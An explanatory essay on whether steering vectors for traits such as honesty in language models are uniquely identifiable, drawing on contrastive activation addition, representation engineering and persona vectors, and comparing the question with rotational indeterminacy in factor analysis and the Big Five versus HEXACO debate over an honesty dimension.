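# Are steering directions for traits like honesty identifiable or arbitrary?

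## What is a steering direction, and what would make one identifiable?

A steering direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers use to make the model show more or less of a trait, such as honesty or flattery. They find it by comparing the numbers the model computes on examples that show the trait with those it computes on examples that lack it. They then add the difference to the model's internal numbers as it writes, which changes the text. The technique requires no retraining and little data, and since 2023 it has become a common way to control and study language models.

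A vector used for control only has to work, but for study it also matters which vector it is. A researcher who calls a direction "the model's representation of honesty" implies that it is the only one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available evidence fixes it uniquely. Psychologists have argued for a century about a similar problem, because the same test scores fit many different sets of underlying traits equally well.

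### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises based on the surrounding tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

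A layer adds its output to the list it receives and leaves the rest standing, so the activation is a running total:

activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + what layer *n* contributes

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to layers adding to the total instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Steering is easy to try in this design because every layer already works by addition. Someone can add a vector after layer 13, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

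### Extracting an honesty vector

The recipe starts with contrastive pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, in which both members of a pair contain the same question but end in different answers. In Braun's honesty example, the question "Is the sky often blue?" is followed by "Yes" in the honest version and "No" in the dishonest one. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) varied the instruction instead. Both members of a pair contain the same true statement, which follows an instruction to be honest in one and dishonest in the other.

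Next the researcher runs every text through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Panickssery and colleagues saved the one at the answer letter; Zou and colleagues saved one for each token of the response. With *h*⁺ for the activations on the honest side and *h*⁻ for those on the dishonest side, the steering vector is the mean difference:

*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the honest examples averaged (5, 2) and the dishonest ones (3, 3). Subtracting the averages gives *v* = (2, −1). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topic, grammar and format, but keeps every systematic difference, including unintended ones. Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations in their format always separate by whether the answer letter was A or B, regardless of the behaviour. If the honest answer were "Yes" in every pair,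 *v* would partly be a vector for the word "Yes", so the honest answer needs to be "Yes" in some pairs and "No" in others.

The last step happens while the model is generating text. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *a v*

where the number *a* sets the strength and a negative *a* pushes the other way. Panickssery and colleagues did this at every token after the user's prompt, for seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. Honesty was not among them, but corrigibility was, meaning readiness to accept correction or modification. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, or insincere flattery, behaved less well: subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, and adding it lowered the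 score too, to 0.60. Large multipliers also degraded the quality of the text.

Zou and colleagues instead used the principal-component variant. They took the difference within each pair, flipped the sign of every other difference, and found the line along which the resulting points spread most, called the first principal component. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the average difference they wanted to find. Alternating the signs preserves that difference as spread. A line has no preferred end, so some labelled examples are needed to determine which way "honest" points. When they added the resulting honesty vector, the model gave true answers in their examples. When they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain said it was in the United States instead of the Himalayas. On TruthfulQA, a set of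 questions that invite popular misconceptions, adding the vectors raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 35.9 to 42.4 percent.

The later form of the method automates writing the pairs. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the researcher supplies a trait and a short description, and a pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposing behaviours. The persona vector is the difference between activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that do not. The work concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Zeng, Emami and Choi later applied the approach to 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

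### Reading a trait and changing it

A direction can be added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, or used as a probe to measure a trait without changing the model. To compute the probe's score, we multiply each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add the products. A higher score indicates more of the trait. Zou and colleagues called their directions "reading vectors" because they can be used this way. Their honesty vector distinguished held-out examples with honest instructions from those with dishonest ones more than 90 percent of the time.

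The direction that reads a trait best is usually not the one that changes it best. For the concept of utility (how pleasant a described situation is), Zou and colleagues compared several ways of computing a direction. The one from logistic regression, a standard method for training a classifier, read the concept most accurately but had almost no effect on the model's behaviour when they added it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this more systematically, using a continuous family of directions running from a near-optimal probe to the plain mean difference. It compared their steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and for sentiment, in three models from different developers, the best probe was never the best steering direction, and directions nearer the mean difference steered better. When the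 comparison was repeated across layers, the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 cases.

A probe's direction can differ from the difference between the honest and dishonest averages, partly because a good probe gives little weight to any number in the activation that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. In the simplest case, the probe's direction is *w* = Σ⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the mean difference and the matrix Σ records how widely activations scatter within each group. If *v* = (2, 2), honest and dishonest examples differ equally, on average, in both numbers. But if the second number has ten times the variance of the first within each group, and the two vary independently, *w* points along (2, 0.2). The probe then gives the second number little weight, even though moving an activation from the dishonest average to the honest one requires shifting both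 numbers equally. So "the honesty direction" could mean either *w* or *v*, and whether either is unique is a separate question.

### What authors claim for a direction

The founding papers describe steering vectors as the model's representations of behaviours or traits, not just as tools for changing behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that averaging over pairs lets them "isolate the direction in the model's latent space corresponding to the target behavior". After finding that a vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, they called it "a general representation of the target behavior". Anthropic's post describes persona vectors as "the patterns the model uses to represent character traits" and says they control those traits. Another Anthropic post, on the typical helpful character of a chatbot, uses a weaker phrase, saying that Assistant-like behaviour is "linked to" one particular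 direction. Zeng and colleagues write of "behavioral directions in activation space", which implies less about what the model represents.

Anthropic tested the vectors by injecting them and observing the change in behaviour. This supports the causal claim that injecting a vector is enough to produce the change, but leaves open whether a different vector would have worked as well.

Zou and colleagues offered another kind of evidence for what they called "a consistent internal concept of truthfulness". They extracted truthfulness directions from three separate sets of examples and used each to choose answers on TruthfulQA. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55.0, 58.9 and 58.2 percent, against 31.0 under the standard procedure. But different directions can produce similar gains, so these results do not establish that the three sets led to one direction.

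Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that saying a vector represents honesty presupposes that the recovered direction is "the unique one doing the causal work".

### Measuring whether two directions agree

Directions are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect the result, so (2, −1) and (4, −2) have a cosine of 1. The vectors (2, −1) and (1, 2) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0.

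Intuition from two or three dimensions is a poor guide to what counts as a high cosine between two directions. For two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis one. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its *d* coordinates sum to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a typical size of about 0.051 for 384 dimensions, which is within roughly 2.9 degrees of a right angle. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than one degree from a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out the exact distributions behind this mathematical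 folklore.

Suppose two attempts at an honesty direction in such a model have a cosine similarity of 0.3. That is about nineteen times the typical chance value, so the attempts have almost certainly picked up something in common, but the directions are also 73 degrees apart. An author can present the same number as agreement or disagreement by choosing which of these facts to report.

The chance value may be too low, because real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 4,096 numbers per activation, Venkatesh and Kurapath found only about 60 dimensions with variation above a small threshold. Random directions within 60 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.13, which makes 0.3 look much less impressive.

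### What identifiability means

Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, except a rescaled copy, produces the same distribution of outputs across all prompts and all steering strengths. They exclude rescaled copies because doubling *v* and halving *a* leaves *h* + *a v* unchanged, so the vector's length is a matter of convention. Two vectors are observationally equivalent if they cannot be distinguished by any available observation.

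More data of the same kind improves a noisy estimate, but it can't determine an unidentifiable quantity. If you know only that two numbers sum to 10, you can't work out the numbers by hearing the sum again. You would need a different kind of data or an added assumption.

Nobody disputes that the recipe above returns exactly one vector for a given model, layer and set of prompts. The dispute is over whether the model has a single honesty direction that the evidence can identify. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour cannot identify it, because the later layers are insensitive to many changes in the activations (the null space). However, their definition of identifiability counts only outputs as evidence, and a researcher who can also inspect activations has more evidence.

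### Three questions to keep apart

"Is this direction real?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does the direction come back when someone estimates it again, from new examples or by another method?
- Do other directions do the same work?
- Does the direction capture the trait it is named after?

A teacher could use shoe size to rank the pupils of a primary school by reading ability. The ranking would be better than chance, since older children have bigger feet and read better. It would also be repeatable, because measuring the feet again the next day would hardly change the order. But height would work about as well, and shoe size is not reading ability, whatever the teacher calls it. Giving pupils larger shoes also wouldn't improve their reading, just as a direction that works as a probe may not work as a steering vector.

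A measure can also test the right thing but give unstable results. A quiz with one question about one paragraph does test reading, but its ranking of readers will change from day to day. Two good reading tests with different passages can replace each other, and both still measure reading. Having a substitute therefore doesn't show that a measure is misnamed, but it does count against calling either test *the* measure of reading. The same applies to a steering vector with many equivalents.

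Cosines and steering effects help least in deciding whether a direction is named correctly, a question psychologists treat as one of construct validity. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting what is false, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A model that is sincerely mistaken is therefore honest but not truthful. A direction extracted from true and false statements might reappear in every new sample and steer reliably, yet track truth even though it is labeled "honesty".

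## Why can factor analysis not settle on one set of traits?

Psychologists were inferring traits such as honesty from questionnaire answers long before anyone looked for an honesty direction in a language model. Their main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, laid the groundwork for it in 1904 by arguing that one general intelligence, later known as *g*, underlies performance on quite different mental tests. However, infinitely many sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well.

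### The factor model

Suppose a school gives its pupils six tests and rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The factor model, in the notation of Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s* (1994), treats a pupil's scores as

*y* = *Fx* + *e*

Here *y* holds the six test scores and *x* holds the pupil's unobserved scores on the factors. *F* is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading is the weight that links a test score to a factor. The remainder *e* is the part of the test scores that the factors don't explain. In this model the remainders are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from the factors.

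Steiger illustrates the idea with house fires. Fires that draw more trucks also do more damage, but only because bigger fires bring more of both. The correlation disappears once we allow for the size of the fire. A factor is supposed to explain correlations in the way the size of the fire does, except that no one has measured it.

If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the model implies

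Σ = *FF*′ + *U*

where Σ is the table of correlations among the tests and *F*′ is *F* with its rows and columns swapped. *U* has the variances of the remainders, known as unique variances, on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. To get the correlation between two different tests, then, we multiply their loadings factor by factor and add the products. Spearman and other early factor analysts found this "almost magical", Steiger writes, because they could test whether a handful of variables might explain all the correlations without ever observing those variables.

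Suppose three verbal tests at the school each have a loading of 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a mathematical factor, while three mathematical tests each have a loading of 0 on the verbal factor and 0.7 on the mathematical factor. Any two verbal tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and any two mathematical tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A verbal test and a mathematical test don't correlate.

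### Rotating the factors

Now multiply the loadings by an orthogonal matrix *T*, which rotates the axes without stretching them. By definition *TT*′ is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1, so

(*FT*)(*FT*)′ = *FTT*′*F*′ = *FF*′

The rotated loadings *FT* imply exactly the same correlations as *F*. There is a rotation for every angle, so anyone who has found one solution with two or more factors has found infinitely many. This is rotational indeterminacy. A rotation of 45 degrees does the following to the six tests:

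| Test | Verbal factor | Mathematical factor | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Grammar | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.49 |

Vocabulary and reading still correlate at 0.57² + 0.57² = 0.64, allowing for rounding. Arithmetic and algebra still correlate at 0.49, because the two minus signs cancel. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the products are −0.28 and 0.28, so the correlation is still 0.

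The two halves of the table describe the pupils quite differently, though. A psychologist who sees the left half will report two separate abilities, verbal and mathematical. In the right half, every test has a positive loading on factor B, which looks like general intelligence, and factor A looks like a leaning towards words rather than numbers. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about intelligence, and they can't settle it using the correlations or the predicted individual scores, because both versions give the same ones. For example, a pupil with a verbal score of 1 and a mathematical score of 0 has a score of 0.71 on both rotated factors, and either description predicts 0.8 on the vocabulary test.

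Suppose we plot each test as a point, with its loadings on two factors as coordinates. The correlations fix where the points lie relative to one another and to the origin, which rotation preserves, but they don't determine the directions of the axes. Psychologists often allow factors to correlate as well, so the axes needn't be perpendicular and there are more ways to choose them.

### Unique variances and factor scores

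Steiger arranges three problems in a hierarchy, with rotation in the middle, and complains that textbooks usually leave out or obscure at least one of them.

The most basic problem is that the unique variances may not be identifiable. If two tests correlate at 0.56 and one factor explains this, the loadings might be 0.8 and 0.7, or any other pair with the same product. Adding tests usually fixes this. Steiger's rule of thumb is that with *p* tests and *m* factors, the unique variances are almost certainly identifiable if (*p* − *m*)² > *p* + *m*. Six tests and two factors meet this condition (16 > 8), but four tests and two factors do not (4 < 6).

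Even if we know the unique variances and have agreed on a rotation, we still don't know the pupils' scores on the factors. The best prediction of a factor score from the tests is a weighted sum of the test scores. But a factor is meant to be more than a weighted sum of these particular tests, and the model barely constrains the remainder. The remainder can be any variable that has the right variance and is uncorrelated with every test (and, if there are several factors, with the remainders of the others).

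The consequences are easiest to see with one factor. Let *d* be the best prediction from the tests, rescaled to a variance of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between the factor and that prediction, called the multiple correlation. Then

*x* = *r d* + √(1 − *r*²) *s*

where *s* is the arbitrary part, also with a variance of 1. If *s* is admissible, so is −*s*, which gives another version of the factor:

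*x** = *r d* − √(1 − *r*²) *s*

Both versions have the same loadings and the same correlations with every test. Because *d* and *s* are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two versions is *r*² − (1 − *r*²), or 2*r*² − 1. This is the lowest correlation that two admissible versions can have, a result the social scientist Louis Guttman published in 1955. With *r* = 0.7 it is −0.02, so two variables that fit the data equally well might rank people in almost unrelated ways. With *r* = 0.5 it is −0.5, so someone high on one version would tend to be low on the other.

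The school's tests do better than that. For the mathematical factor, *r* is 0.86, which most people would consider high, but two versions of "mathematical ability" could correlate as low as 0.48. The verbal factor has stronger loadings, so its minimum is higher, at 0.68. Testing more pupils wouldn't raise either minimum, because the calculation already assumes the correlations are known exactly.

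Steiger takes this as a reason to prefer components, which are defined as weighted sums of the tests and so have no arbitrary part. In his view, we know only the part of a factor that we can compute from the tests, and that part is a component. But components have the rotation problem too, because we can rotate a pair of weighted sums just as freely as a pair of factors.

### Wilson, Spearman and the revival of the 1970s

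The problem of factor scores came up first. Soon after Spearman published *The Abilities of Man* in 1927, he discussed it at a dinner at Harvard, where the mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson tried to explain that *g* might not be unique. Neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. Wilson published it in 1928, in a review of the book for *Science* and in a separate mathematical paper, and continued to press it for more than a decade. Spearman's theory had a single general factor, so there were no axes to rotate, and the dispute was over whether the tests determined each person's *g*. Spearman defended "the uniqueness of *g*" in two papers of the 1930s, and the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio looked for conditions under which *g* would be, in the words of his title, "real and unique except in sign".

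Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s*, writes that psychologists then more or less forgot the early discussion while they developed and popularised factor analysis with several factors. The discussion resumed in the 1970s, when Peter Schönemann and others published new results on how far equivalent factors could differ, and people repeated many of the old arguments.

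The main defence is that the six tests are only a sample from a much larger domain of possible tests. As researchers add more tests of the same factor, *r* approaches 1 and the arbitrary part shrinks. If all loadings are 0.7, going from three mathematical tests to ten raises the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor from 0.48 to 0.81, and a hundred tests raise it to 0.98. In 1990 Stanley Mulaik, who wrote a standard textbook on factor analysis, gave a more practical version of this defence, describing a series of studies in which researchers keep adding tests and checking whether the earlier factors still hold up.

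Steiger replied that this changes nothing for an analyst working with actual data. If the latest study supports the earlier factors, they are exactly as well determined as its tests make them, and the formula applies to those tests. If the study doesn't support them, the analyst can say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or that the people were different. Steiger also thought new tests would almost certainly fail to fit the old factors.

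Steiger also objects that the defence is circular, because nobody has defined the larger domain independently of the factor. Someone could take one version of the factor, *x*, and construct endless further tests that depend on it. Those tests would fit the model and single out *x*. Someone else could do the same for another version, *x**. The original tests fit both extended sets equally well, so we can't use them to tell which set is the "right" domain.

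### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Leon Thurstone, the American psychologist who did most to extend the method to several factors, wanted each factor to be a "scientifically meaningful category". He proposed choosing the rotation that gives the most zero loadings, a criterion called simple structure. Rohe and Zeng quote his five rules for it in the 2020 preprint of *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Roughly, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and few tests should load on both factors in any pair. The left half of the school's table meets this ideal, while the right half has no zeros.

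Thurstone also plotted the loadings for each pair of factors. In a convincing case, most points lay near the origin or along two "radial streaks", and he could draw the axes through the streaks. He admitted that if the points filled a circle evenly, no choice of axes would be convincing. He was surprised to meet "a storm of protest from the statisticians", but he hadn't proved that a simple structure was unique and wrote only that his rules were probably sufficient.

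In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the search into a calculation called varimax, which is still the most popular rotation. It picks the rotation that maximises

*V* = sum over factors of [mean of *f*⁴ − (mean of *f*²)²]

where *f* runs over the loadings on a factor. The quantity in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings, which is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero. In the school's table *V* is 0.162 for the verbal and mathematical factors and 0.003 for the rotated pair, so varimax clearly prefers the former.

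But this preference is built into the formula. If the pupils really differed in general intelligence and in a leaning towards words, with the loadings in the right half of the table, the correlations would be the same, so varimax would still return verbal and mathematical ability. Steiger suspects that as computers made rotation available to everyone, people stopped asking why they should expect simple structure.

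In 1956, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the data cannot determine where the axes belong. Averages, variances and correlations describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so the scores have no other feature that could help locate the axes. Textbooks have repeated the result ever since, and often recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has asked "how on Earth can we interpret" factors that anyone can rotate at will.

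### When the data do fix the axes

Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, answer that the Gaussian case is the exception. They start from a theorem of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which shows that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after any rotation. For two independent Gaussian factors with a variance of 1, the density is proportional to

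exp(−*x*₁²/2) × exp(−*x*₂²/2) = exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of people's scores is a round cloud with no natural axes. Now suppose the factors are independent and extreme scores are more common than in a bell curve. Someone with an extreme score on one factor will usually have an ordinary score on the other, so the cloud has arms along the true axes. These arms are Thurstone's radial streaks again, but in a plot of people's scores.

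The relevant measure is kurtosis, written κ: the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian variable and usually higher for one with heavy tails, meaning more extreme values. If two independent factors have the same kurtosis and we look along a line at an angle θ to the first, the kurtosis along that line is

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

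With κ = 9, this expression equals 9 along the true axes and 6 halfway between them. Varimax, applied to the scores, picks the axes that maximize it, so it finds the true ones. With κ = 3, the second term vanishes and the expression equals 3 at every angle, which is why varimax cannot find the true axes when the factors are Gaussian.

In the version of the result that Rohe and Zeng presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 2022, varimax recovers the factors, except for their order and signs, given enough data and three conditions: people are independent draws from the same distribution, the factors are independent of one another, and each factor has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis above 3. Rohe and Zeng also proved that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was unknowingly checking a condition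 under which the axes are identifiable.

Rohe and Zeng tried the method on citations among 22,688 academic journals. With ten factors, the axes matched recognisable fields such as medicine, economics and dentistry, although the method had no information about fields. With 50 factors, probability and statistics journals formed one factor, and with 100 they split into two. They think no single number of factors is correct and that the choice depends on the purpose. So even when the data fix the axes, a researcher still has to decide how many factors to use.

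Published responses to the paper were favorable but pointed out clear limits. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated two factors without noise. When the kurtosis was 9, going from 100 to 500 observations cut the typical error in the factor scores from 0.17 to 0.08 standard deviations. When the kurtosis was 3.25, the same increase cut the error only from 0.34 to 0.30. Low kurtosis can therefore reduce accuracy as much as noise does, and more data may barely help.

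Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved that varimax fails when the number of observations is below roughly the square of the number of factors. This limit hardly matters for five or six personality traits, but a thousand factors would need about a million observations. The sample size they proved sufficient also grows without limit as the kurtosis approaches 3.

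The choice of axes also depends on the rotation criterion. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared varimax with a rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values. The alternative did better when half of the true factor scores were exactly zero, while varimax did better when the scores were heavy-tailed but rarely zero. The later *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) refines the calculation by finding the axes one at a time, but it still requires independent factors with heavy tails.

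Pargent, Goretzko and von Oertzen (2022), in *Electronic Supplemental Material*, looked for streaks in real answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire. They found none in people's scores, but they did find noisy streaks in the loadings. The questionnaire's designers had set out to write items that each measure only one factor, so these streaks may well show where the designers put the axes, which is weak evidence about where the axes of personality lie.

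Pargent and colleagues' second example, 1,821 variables recorded by smartphones, shows that streaks can result from how the variables are scaled. With the variables on a common scale, people's scores again had no clear streaks. Without that step, clear streaks appeared, which the researchers traced to a few location variables with very large variances.

### Honesty in the Big Five and HEXACO

Psychologists disagree about whether honesty should be its own axis. The Big Five, the most widely used model of personality, has no honesty dimension. Its dimensions are Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability (or its opposite, Neuroticism) and Intellect or Openness. The rival HEXACO model has six dimensions, one of which is Honesty-Humility.

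Both models come from studies in which people rate themselves on the common personality adjectives of a language. *The IPIP–HEXACO scales* (Ashton, Lee and Goldberg, 2007) recounts that the early English studies produced the Big Five, and that later studies in several other languages repeatedly found a sixth factor, ranging from words like "sincere" and "fair" to words like "sly" and "greedy". HEXACO adds this factor, Honesty-Humility, but also groups some of the other traits differently. Patience and irritability, for example, belong mainly to Emotional Stability in some English studies and to Agreeableness in HEXACO. Some traits also fall between factors. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, a description of the questionnaire, notes that sympathy and soft-heartedness tend to "migrate" between Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality.

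In *The HEXACO Personality Space Before and After Re-Rotation* (2024), Ashton, Lee and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement between HEXACO and the Big Five is due to rotation. They rotated the six HEXACO dimensions until five of them matched the Big Five as closely as possible, and checked the result in new samples. The new Agreeableness was a blend of HEXACO Agreeableness, Emotionality and Honesty-Humility. The remaining dimension was unrelated to the Big Five and contrasted Honesty-Humility with HEXACO Agreeableness.

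Before the rotation, Honesty-Humility was the trait most strongly correlated with selfishness and cheating. Afterwards, the new Agreeableness and the leftover dimension shared those correlations. Sex differences, which had mainly involved Emotionality, now appeared in both Agreeableness and Neuroticism.

Suppose, for illustration, that cheating correlates at −0.40 with Honesty-Humility and at 0 with HEXACO Agreeableness, and that the two dimensions are uncorrelated. If we replace them with their sum and their difference, which is a 45-degree rotation, cheating correlates at −0.28 with each. The new dimensions predict cheating just as well, because the squared correlations add up to 0.16 either way, but cheating no longer correlates with only one dimension. The original result therefore can't show that the HEXACO axes are the right ones unless we also assume that a behaviour should correlate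 mainly with one real trait. That assumption would be Thurstone's preference for simplicity again, applied to behaviour instead of test items.

Dropping a dimension loses explained variance, unlike rotating the axes. In this example, a Big Five researcher who kept only the sum would lose half of it. So the dispute includes an empirical question, whether five dimensions leave out something useful, in addition to the choice of axes, which the correlations can't settle. Ashton and colleagues weigh the practical usefulness of the Big Five's Agreeableness and Neuroticism against the simplicity and theoretical clarity of the original HEXACO factors.

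Defenders of the Big Five argue that their model already covers honesty. Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items*, a blog analysis, fitted the Big Five and HEXACO models to HEXACO's own questionnaire using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a pattern of loadings and tests how well it fits. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the five-factor version scored 0.927 and two six-factor versions scored 0.926 and 0.927. All four narrower traits that make up Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed avoidance) also loaded on a general Agreeableness factor. The post calls the choice between the models "a relatively minor stylistic choice".

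That is a reasonable reading of the fit, but the five-factor version included an extra factor for what the honesty traits share beyond Agreeableness, so it still contains honesty at a lower level. How strongly honesty correlates with the Big Five also depends on the questionnaire. The same post cites a correlation of only 0.26 between Honesty-Humility and a short Big Five scale of Agreeableness. *Using the Big Five Aspect Scales* pooled four samples with 1,586 people in total and found that every HEXACO dimension, including Honesty-Humility, correlated at 0.51 or more with at least one of the narrower Big Five scales.

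Replication Index proposes looking for traits that load on Honesty-Humility and not on Agreeableness, a test that might favour HEXACO. But whoever writes the items partly controls the outcome. When Ashton, Lee and Goldberg built their public-domain HEXACO questionnaire, its honesty and agreeableness scales at first correlated at 0.49. After they replaced twelve items that overlapped too much with the other dimension, the correlation fell to 0.41 in the same 411 people.

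## Does the rotation problem carry over to steering directions?

The rotation problem carries over only partly. A factor analyst must infer both the factors and the loadings from test scores alone. A researcher who extracts an honesty direction knows which examples were honest and can read all of the model's weights and activations. This extra information removes most of the freedom to rotate. It is still somewhat unclear how to measure angles between directions, and the choice of examples is a bigger problem.

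### What labels settle

Factor analysts calculate a factor first, then name it by looking at which tests load on it. With contrastive pairs, researchers sort the examples into honest and dishonest before calculating a direction. The activations for those sorted examples then determine the mean difference uniquely. If we rotate all the activations, the mean difference rotates with them and still runs from the average dishonest example to the average honest one.

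*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a difference of means doesn't depend on a notion of length or angle, since it takes only averaging and subtraction. Principal component analysis does depend on one, because stretching one coordinate can change which direction has the most spread.

The principal-component variant also makes little use of the labels, which can greatly change the result. Suppose four honest-minus-dishonest differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0). If we flip the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues did, the average square is 4 for the first number and 1 for the second, so the first principal component lies along the first axis, like the mean. If the second numbers were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the mean would still be (2, 0), but the average squares would be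 4 and 9. The first principal component would then lie along the second axis, perpendicular to the mean, where the pairs differ most from one another. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, and the other methods often do not.

Full rotational freedom returns when there are no labels. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, consider pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways, such as a description of a pretty pink matte frame and one of an ugly grey metallic frame. If the model represents concepts linearly, the difference between the two activations is a weighted sum of one vector for beauty, one for colour and one for texture.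 A method that only has to reconstruct such differences can find the space those vectors span, but not the vectors themselves, because any set of mixtures that spans the same space works equally well. This is more freedom than factor analysis with uncorrelated factors allows, since the mixtures can stretch the axes as well as turn them. To recover the individual vectors, Joshi and colleagues look for the explanation that uses the fewest concept changes per pair. Their proof requires the set of concepts that change to vary enough between pairs, but it allows most concepts to change in any one pair.

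### Rewriting the model's coordinates

There is another argument for arbitrariness that looks much like the proof of rotational indeterminacy. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, and let *A* be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Replace *h* with *Ah*, *W* with *WA*⁻¹ and the steering vector *v* with *Av*. Then the next layer receives

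*WA*⁻¹(*Ah* + *a Av*)

= *WA*⁻¹*A*(*h* + *a v*)

= *W*(*h* + *a v*)

The rewritten model behaves exactly like the original, with and without steering, although its steering vector may point somewhere else entirely.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give this argument in an appendix, and note that nobody can carry it out by steering a frozen model, because it requires changing the weights. With *W* fixed, adding *Av* instead of *v* produces *W*(*h* + *a Av*), which is generally a different result. This is where the comparison with factor analysis fails. Pupils' test scores come without loadings attached, so verbal and mathematical ability compete with the rotated pair as descriptions of the same pupils. A downloaded model comes with its weights, and those weights go with *v*. The existence of another model in which *Av* does the same job is no reason to doubt that this one has a single honesty direction,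 any more than the existence of maps in feet makes a distance in metres ambiguous. (Venkatesh and Kurapath's main argument, from the null space, holds the weights fixed and is a separate matter.)

The rewriting does affect angles between directions. Take an honesty direction (1, 1) and a modesty direction (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and let *A* triple the first number. The directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. A researcher would describe honesty and modesty as unrelated in the first model and closely related in the second, even though the two models would write identical text.

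Comparisons between a probe and a steering vector change differently. Yao and colleagues show that when a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, a probe *w* has to become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, to keep giving the same scores. If the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1), they become (1/3, 1) and (3, 1). The probe's score for the steering vector stays at 2, but the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.6.

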